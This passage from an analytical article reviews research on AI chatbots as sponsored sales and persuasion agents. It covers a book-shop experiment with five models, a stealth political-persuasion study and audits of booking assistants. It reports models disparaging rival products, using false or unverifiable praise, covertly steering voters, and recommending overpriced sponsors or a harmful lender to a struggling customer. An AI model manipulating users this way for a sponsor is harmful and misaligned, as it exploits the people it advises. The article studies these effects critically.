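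The Explicit arm's instructions left out the line about consent, which is another difference between the labelled and unlabelled chatbots. The omission doesn't seem to have mattered much in that arm, since the models used almost the same sales techniques in both arms. But there was also less to object to in the Explicit arm, because the label disclosed the sponsorship.

Researchers could measure the effect of the line without recruiting anyone by running a few thousand conversations with simulated shoppers, including the line in a random half, and counting refusals and sales techniques. If the two halves differed, they could repeat the comparison with people.

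### Do the five models differ?

In Chat–Persuasion, 67.9% of the people who talked to Claude Opus 4.5 chose a sponsored book, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.2. This difference of 20.3 pp wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which raised the p-value from 0.008 to 0.144, because the groups were small. With about 80 people per model, the standard error is near 5.5 pp for each share and 7.7 pp for the difference, which gives an interval from about 5 to 35 pp for the difference.

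To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% level, researchers need this many people per model:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*².

The 1.96 is the usual threshold in standard errors. The 0.84 provides the 80% chance, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For shares around the 61.2% of Chat–Persuasion, a single comparison without correction looks like this:

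| True difference between two models | Chance of detecting it with 80 people per model | People per model needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 10% | about 1,490 |
| 10 pp | 26% | about 370 |
| 15 pp | 50% | about 160 |
| 20 pp | 75% | about 90 |

The experiment would therefore usually miss a difference of 10 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to a shop choosing a model. At the required 370 people per model, testing five models would take 1,850 people in a single arm, nearly as many as took part in the whole experiment. Correcting for multiple comparisons would raise the number further.

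Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models and conclude that the ability to sell is "a property of the current generation of frontier language models as a class". The results support this insofar as all five models persuaded many people in Chat–Persuasion, but they don't show that the models are equally persuasive.

The published adjusted p-values are consistent with a correction for all forty comparisons at once (ten pairs of models in each of the four chat arms). Applying the same method to the Subtle arm alone would make the 21.9 percentage point gap there between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 significant, with an adjusted p-value of about 0.04.

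A single chi-square test avoids the forty comparisons. It adds up how far each model's share lies from its arm's average, relative to what chance would produce. The total across the four arms is 31.2. If the models were equal in every arm, the total would average about 16 and would be at least as high as 31.2 only about 1.3% of the time. The researchers hadn't planned this test, so the result needs confirmation, but it makes equality a poor default assumption.

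The mix of models also affects the averages. In Chat–Placement, where nobody told the models to sell, 37.5% of Claude's users chose a sponsored book, compared with 21.0% for both Gemini and Qwen. Without Claude, the arm's rate would be 24.1%, with an interval from 19.5 to 28.8% that includes the 20% chance level. Dropping the highest of five results always lowers the average, so this doesn't prove Claude behaved differently. But the instructions let the models mention specific books in their replies, and the saved conversations could show whether Claude talked more about the first book.

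### Which sales techniques worked?

To find out how the models persuaded people, two researchers read samples of conversations and listed eleven techniques, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. They both coded 75 descriptions and agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.87. (Kappa is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.) They agreed least on whether a description was flat, with a kappa of 0.67. Three language models then coded all the conversations in the persuasion arms.

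The coding models were given the name of the sponsored book, along with an instruction to ignore it. This information may have made them more likely to find a sales pitch for that book, which would exaggerate the differences. Hiding the field would have been safer, at least for the ten techniques unrelated to sponsorship.

For each conversation, the researchers calculated how much more often a technique appeared in descriptions of sponsored books than in the others. They then used a regression to see which of these gaps predicted the choice of a sponsored book:

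*Y* = constant + β₁Δ₁ + … + β₁₁Δ₁₁ + (arm and model) + error.

*Y* is 1 if the person chose a sponsored book and 0 otherwise, and each Δ is the gap for one technique. The regression includes terms for arm and model, so it compares conversations with the same model in the same arm. Each β is the predicted change in the persuasion rate if a technique goes from equal use to one-sided use favouring the sponsored book. The table shows the seven techniques for which the paper's text gives a gap in Chat–Persuasion.

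| Technique | Gap in use, sponsored minus other books | Predicted change in persuasion rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional praise | +96 pp | −8.0 pp | −22.4 to 6.5 |
| Linking the book to the person's tastes | +65 pp | 11.8 pp | 3.8 to 19.8 |
| Unverifiable praise from critics or readers | +43 pp | 4.3 pp | −3.6 to 12.1 |
| Popularity as a reason to read | +33 pp | −2.6 pp | −10.9 to 5.7 |
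| Provably false praise | +3 pp | −16.3 pp | −42.3 to 9.7 |
| Caveats and discouragement (hedging) | −55 pp | 20.9 pp | 10.9 to 31.0 |
| Flat descriptions | −42 pp | 18.9 pp | 7.7 to 30.0 |

Salvi and colleagues infer from the results for hedging and flat descriptions that the models' power "rests more on diminishing alternatives than on enhancing sponsored products". The first row of the table gives a reason to doubt this, because it shows that the models praised nearly every sponsored book. There were hardly any conversations without praise to compare with, so praise could have been essential even if it did not predict people's choices. The researchers mention this problem.

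Very rare techniques cause the opposite problem. For provably false criticism, the regression predicts a change of 145 percentage points, with an interval from −185 to 475. A rate can't rise by more than 100 points, so the estimate shows only that the data contain almost no examples of this technique.

The researchers also used the regression to explain why the subtle chatbot persuaded fewer people. Their method, mediation analysis, multiplies the change in each technique between two arms by that technique's β. The gap for flat descriptions shrank by 34 pp in the Subtle arm, which accounts for 0.34 × 18.9 = 6.4 pp of lost persuasion. The same calculation gives 3.6 pp for hedging and 3.8 pp for linking books to people's tastes. All eleven techniques together account for 11.8 of the 20.5 pp of lost persuasion, or 57% (interval 5.9 to 17.6 pp). The change in techniques is a causal effect, because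 the researchers randomised people within each study and the instructions differed sharply. But β is not a causal effect, so these estimates are no more reliable than β itself.

β can be biased because the models chose their techniques in response to the shopper and the books. Suppose a shopper asks for a funny novel set in a lighthouse, and of the five books only the sponsored one has a lighthouse in it. The model can honestly warn that the other four don't fit. The shopper takes the lighthouse book, as she would have done without the warning, but her choice still raises the estimated effect of hedging. Choosing the sponsored book at random makes sponsored and unsponsored books fit requests equally well on average, but not in every conversation.

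The researchers could easily check part of this by adding the sponsored book's match score to the regression, since the search software already scores how closely each book matches the request. If the 20.9 percentage point estimate for hedging then fell sharply, the closeness of the match would explain much of that estimate.

Differences between people can also distort the results. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had persuaders try to win a target over to one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. When OpenAI's o3 had to find out what the target knew and wanted, it did no better than chance if the target was a strictly rational program. Yet it outperformed human persuaders when the targets were people. Moore and colleagues attribute success partly to the targets, including how cooperative they are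 and how easily rhetoric sways them. In the bookshop, a cooperative shopper may tell the chatbot more about her tastes, which lets it tailor its pitch, and may also be more inclined to take its advice. Tailored pitches would then succeed more often even if tailoring had no effect.

Researchers have to assign a technique at random to find out what it does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) does something similar with whole strategies. In one condition, the models received one of 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts, so the listener couldn't influence which strategy the model was told to use. For the bookshop, the software could independently randomise, with equal probability, whether the chatbot adds caveats to the rival books and whether it describes them in a flat or lively way. Because every participant counts towards both comparisons, about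 800 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point effect from either technique.

The researchers would still have to check that only the intended technique changed. When Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o for extremely persuasive explanations, the explanations stayed similar in length but also became exaggerated and manipulative. Flat descriptions are nearly always short, so to separate the effect of dullness from that of brevity, the researchers would need a third version of the rival books' descriptions that is as long as the sponsored book's but thoroughly boring.

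## Do the results hold outside the experiment?

Even a well-run experiment measures an effect only under its own conditions. Participants in the book experiment shopped once, for one cheap kind of product, with nothing else to do and no other source to consult, and the chatbot was instructed to push hard. Ordinary shopping differs in all of these ways, and some of the differences would strengthen the effect while others would weaken it.

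Most participants valued their book at less than a dollar, so they had little to lose by giving in to the chatbot. Someone buying a laptop has more reason to resist, but she probably knows less about laptops than a regular reader knows about novels, so she may rely more on advice. A chatbot has little to praise about printer paper, and the buyer can sort by price. Salvi and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results hold for expensive products and standardised goods. For expensive products, it is hard to guess even whether a chatbot would be more or less persuasive than in the experiment.

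Inattention could also either weaken or strengthen a chatbot's influence, since a distracted shopper may skip the sales talk or take the first thing the chatbot suggests. The SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues points to the second possibility, because everyone who sent the language model a single query about the misleading pair of cars accepted its answer.

The lack of other sources almost certainly made the chatbot more persuasive. Participants had agreed not to look the books up online, whereas a real customer can read reviews or ask a friend. If a third of shoppers did so, and this completely cancelled the effect of the promotion on them, the persuasion rate in Chat–Persuasion would fall from 61.2% to about 47%.

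### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Salvi and colleagues suggest that repeated use of a shopping assistant could build trust and strengthen the effect, or make people more sceptical. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested repeated use in politics. They gave 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and file uploads. After everyone had used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups for eight weeks.

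In the stealth arm, the assistant had instructions to argue against each person's earlier view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this only in passing, when there was a natural opening, and at most once per session. People in the control arm used the assistant without these instructions. People in the third arm did too, but they also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

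Eight weeks of stealth argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations towards the assistant's side, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The interval for the smaller effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the 21-to-1 ratio is very uncertain, and the roughly tenfold gap on the full opinion scale is a better guide.

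Low exposure explains some of the gap. After five weeks, the assistant had raised basic income with only a third of the people in the stealth arm. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and by the end the share had risen to 60%. Assignment to the stealth arm raised the share of people who got the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by this increase, as economists do when they calculate a persuasion rate, gives about 0.07 standard deviations for people the argument reached, so exposure accounts for a factor of about two.

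The remaining factor of about five reflects how weak the message was and how long ago people had read it. The assistant wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The survey came immediately after the open conversation but often weeks after a stealth remark. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, less than a third of the effect of the open conversation. This group wasn't random, so the figure is only a rough guide. A demand effect may also have inflated the result for the open conversation, because participants answered the same questions just before and just after a chat that was obviously meant to persuade them.

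More exposure didn't bring more persuasion. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would offer. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, but the effect on their opinions was about the same. Weekly surveys didn't show the effect building up over time either. However, even the top third got only about two brief remarks in eight weeks, so this is weak evidence about an assistant that makes a sales pitch every day.

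People noticed the steering slightly. On five-point scales, participants in the stealth arm rated the assistant 0.13 points higher than the control arm did for trying to persuade them, and rated their inclination to keep using it 0.14 points lower. They didn't use it less, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

When Velez and colleagues checked their two models on Prolific, a similar open conversation moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 among the voters. The gap needn't be due to Prolific, because the voters had answered a question about basic income every week for two months, which may have made their opinions firmer. Still, it is a reason to suspect that experiments on Prolific somewhat overestimate persuasion.

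### Why shopping is different

In three respects, shopping with an assistant is more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of passing remarks. The customer raises the subject herself. She decides within minutes, so the effect of the pitch doesn't need to last. And the pitch usually doesn't have to change her mind, since she may have no opinion about the five thrillers in front of her. A general assistant that slipped a mattress brand into a chat about insomnia would be closer to the stealth arm.

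The voter study therefore can't show whether a persuasive shopping assistant works as well on the tenth visit as on the first. To find out, researchers would have to give people an assistant for their own shopping over several months and randomly assign some of them a version that promotes products. That version would have to pick the sponsored product at random each time, so that the researchers know how often people would choose it by chance. They would then compare the share of sponsored choices on early and late visits.

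They would also have to count people who stopped using the assistant, because dropout could otherwise make the assistant look more persuasive every month even though it was selling to fewer people. They would need to include purchases in other shops and returned goods too.

Repeated choices would make the results more precise, though less so than the same number of choices by different people, because some people are always easier to persuade. If each of *N* people makes *m* choices, and any two choices by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the study is about as precise as one in which this many people choose once:

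*N* × *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

With 400 people per arm, ten choices each and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's choices, each arm would have the equivalent of about 1,430 independent choices (4,000 / 2.8). That would be enough to detect a 5.7 pp drop caused by a "Sponsored" label, which the book experiment was too small to detect.

### What purchase records show

*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, a study in *Marketing Science*, uses records of real purchases on 973 shopping sites from August 2024 to July 2025. The sites had combined revenue of $20 billion. People who followed a link from ChatGPT made just over 50,000 purchases, and people who arrived in other ways made 164 million. No shop had paid for the ChatGPT links, so the data cover ChatGPT directing people to shops, not trying to sell them products.

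The main outcome is the conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase. After adjustment for the site, device and month, visitors from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 26%. The difference was not statistically significant in six of the twelve alternative analyses. Visitors from advertisements on social networks were 53% less likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, while those from affiliate links were 86% more likely. The conversion rate for ChatGPT visitors was relatively better in complex product categories, which fits the idea that people find advice more useful when a product is hard to judge.

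These figures don't show that ChatGPT is worse than a search engine at getting people to buy, because different people use the two. Suppose 6% of visitors who already know what they want buy something, compared with 1% of those who are still browsing. If 40% of search visitors and 20% of ChatGPT visitors know what they want, the conversion rates will be 3% and 2%, even if neither tool has changed anyone's mind.

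Shops add to the problem by crediting each sale to the last link the customer followed. Someone who chooses an espresso machine with ChatGPT's help and then finds the shop through Google counts as a search customer. Someone the chatbot talks out of buying may never visit the shop, in which case she doesn't appear in the data. Industry reports cited in the study disagree widely, as one would expect if the mix of visitors varies. In one, visitors from ChatGPT bought nearly nine times as often as search visitors (15.9% against 1.8%), while in another, visitors from chatbots bought 9% less often than other visitors.

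Conversion rates also can't measure steering, because they show whether people buy but not whether they would otherwise have bought a different product. A retailer could measure the assistant's effect on both whether people buy and which products they choose by offering it to a random group of visitors and instructing it to promote certain products to a random subset of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the conversion rate from 3.0% to 3.3%, the retailer would need about 53,000 visitors in each group. The average site in the *Marketing Science* data had about 254,000 visits a week, and many retailers could therefore finish such a test within days. Zac and Gal's participants did buy clothes on Amazon, but in a laboratory and with money from the researchers.

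### How chatbots carry advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By coincidence, Salvi and colleagues started recruiting for their Explicit and Subtle arms on the same day, which is another reason to doubt comparisons between those arms and the January ones. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records launches in five more countries by August, including Britain and Japan. At the end of that month, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year.

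According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements don't alter the chatbot's answers. Users of the free plan and the cheapest paid plan may see a labelled advertisement below a response. Advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers can't shape or rank its answers. By default, the model can't see which advertisement is on the screen, but a user can share it with the model and ask about it.

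OpenAI chooses advertisements by their relevance to the conversation and by how much advertisers bid. If users allow personalisation, it can also use their past chats and ChatGPT's memories of them. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns. So a language model helps select the advertisement, but it is not supposed to argue for the product in the answer.

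None of the book experiment's arms matches this. Even in Chat–Placement, which had no sales talk, the sponsored book came first among the chatbot's own recommendations and carried no label. The 61.2% from Chat–Persuasion therefore shows what could happen if a company instructed its model to sell, not what happens with advertising in ChatGPT as OpenAI presents it. OpenAI's promise doesn't bind a retailer that builds its own assistant.

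The promise also comes from the company that sells the advertisements. In March, it reported that the test had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures. Outsiders could check the promise about answers by sending the same shopping questions from many free and paid accounts. Paid plans above the cheapest have no advertisements, so if free accounts recommended advertisers' products more often, the answers would not be independent of the advertising. The outsiders would have to make sure both kinds of account used the same model.

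A newer format is closer to the persuasion arms. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reports that the test involves some US advertisers, and that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

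Talking to a sponsored agent resembles the Explicit arm, where people knew about the promotion and 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. But people who talk to a sponsored agent have already clicked on its advertisement, so they are probably interested in the product. They also know that one company is behind the whole conversation, while shoppers in the Explicit arm talked to what seemed to be an adviser, which recommended five books and favoured one. The bookshop figure therefore can't predict how well sponsored agents will sell.

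Since May 2025, Google has shown desktop users advertisements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). But Anthropic has chosen to remain ad-free, according to *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search*, from the trade site Search Engine World.

### How hard do models push without strict orders?

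Salvi and colleagues ordered their models to sell, but a real company might only hint that they should. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants for a travel site. The system prompt suggested prioritizing certain airlines but left the decision to the model. When a simulated customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at about half the price.

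Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When the customer described money troubles and the sponsors included a lender whose loans would probably harm her, GPT-5.1 recommended that lender 71% of the time.

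Many models therefore favour a sponsor even without a strong instruction. But a model's willingness to favour a sponsor is different from its ability to persuade. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest persuasion rate in Chat–Persuasion in the book experiment, yet it was one of the models that most often put the customer first when it had only a hint. An experiment that orders every model to sell can't detect this difference, which would matter to a company that relies on a mild instruction.

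Wu and colleagues measured what the models recommended but didn't test what people chose. A customer who sees both prices may well ignore a recommendation to pay double. She can also change the recommendation by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Maier and colleagues repeated the test on ten models whose weights anyone can download, and these recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. The rate fell to 1.0% when the simulated customer asked for the table first.

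A table works well for two similar flights because customers can choose by price. It would probably help less with novels, because the model would have to rate how gripping each one is. Customers also have to suspect that they need a table, and most people in the book experiment reported no bias.

Maier and colleagues also show how easily such audits go wrong. They used a language model to judge whether each answer recommended the sponsored flight, but in the first version of their audit, the model ran out of space before giving its verdict. As a result, they measured the share of sponsored recommendations at 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%.

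In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations with no sponsor, in which users asked five models for information or advice on subjects such as marketing, politics and mental health. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, to look for 40 persuasion techniques. It found at least one in 7,654 of the 7,657 model replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same questions from Reddit.

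This sounds alarming mainly because the definition of persuasion is so broad. It includes encouragement and logical appeals, which were the most common technique and appeared in 69% of the model replies. A reply that gives reasons for its advice therefore counts as persuasive even if only the user benefits. Longer replies also have more room for techniques, and Poungpeth and colleagues count how often techniques occur without measuring whether they change anyone's mind. Their audit suggests that persuasive language is normal for these models, so an auditor who wants to detect steering should check whether replies consistently favour particular products rather than look for persuasive language.

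### Does persuasive ability become influence?

*Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), an essay, argues for concern about chatbots that depend on advertising. It cites a review of 121 randomised trials in which AI shifted people's perceptions, attitudes and behaviour about as well as humans did. A chatbot no more persuasive than a salesperson could still have a very large total influence because it can talk to millions of customers at once.

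Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that models persuade well in experiments but doubts that this will make as much difference as some people claim. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Experiments don't test the first difficulty because researchers pay people to talk to the chatbot.

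Simon cites an estimate that winning over one voter in a political campaign costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating the text costs very little, so most of the money presumably goes on getting voters to listen. Reaching voters was also a problem in the voter study, where four in ten people in the stealth arm never got the message.

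The argument is weaker for shopping, because a customer who asks which vacuum cleaner to buy is already paying attention and often has no firm view. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* cites a finding that only 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involve products people could buy. But ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so that is still a very large number of conversations.

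Salvi and colleagues add that their experiment may understate what advertisers could achieve, because a real advertiser could pitch a product chosen for the customer instead of one drawn at random. Political experiments offer little support for this. Simon notes that tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics hardly made them more persuasive. But choosing a different product for each customer is a much bigger change than rewording an argument for the same policy.

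Better targeting would probably raise the share of people who choose the sponsored product, but it could still reduce the effect of the promotion. In Chat–Persuasion, the chatbot persuaded at least 51.5% of the people who would not have chosen a sponsored book by chance. Suppose that targeting raises the share of customers who would choose the sponsored product without any promotion from 20% to 40%, and that the chatbot persuades 51.5% of the rest. The total share choosing the product then rises from 61.2% to 70.9%, but the promotion adds only 30.9 pp instead of 41.2 pp. Targeted promotion would have a larger effect than random promotion only if the chatbot persuaded more than 69% of the remaining customers.

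That might happen if an advertiser targeted undecided customers rather than those who already liked the product. A chatbot could readily identify them from the conversation, for example when someone hesitates between two vacuum cleaners. Advertisers' bids can have the opposite effect, because the highest bid may be for the product with the largest profit margin rather than the best fit. Customers could then find the product easier to refuse, as with a flight at twice the price, but those who accepted would lose more than someone who bought a slightly less suitable novel.
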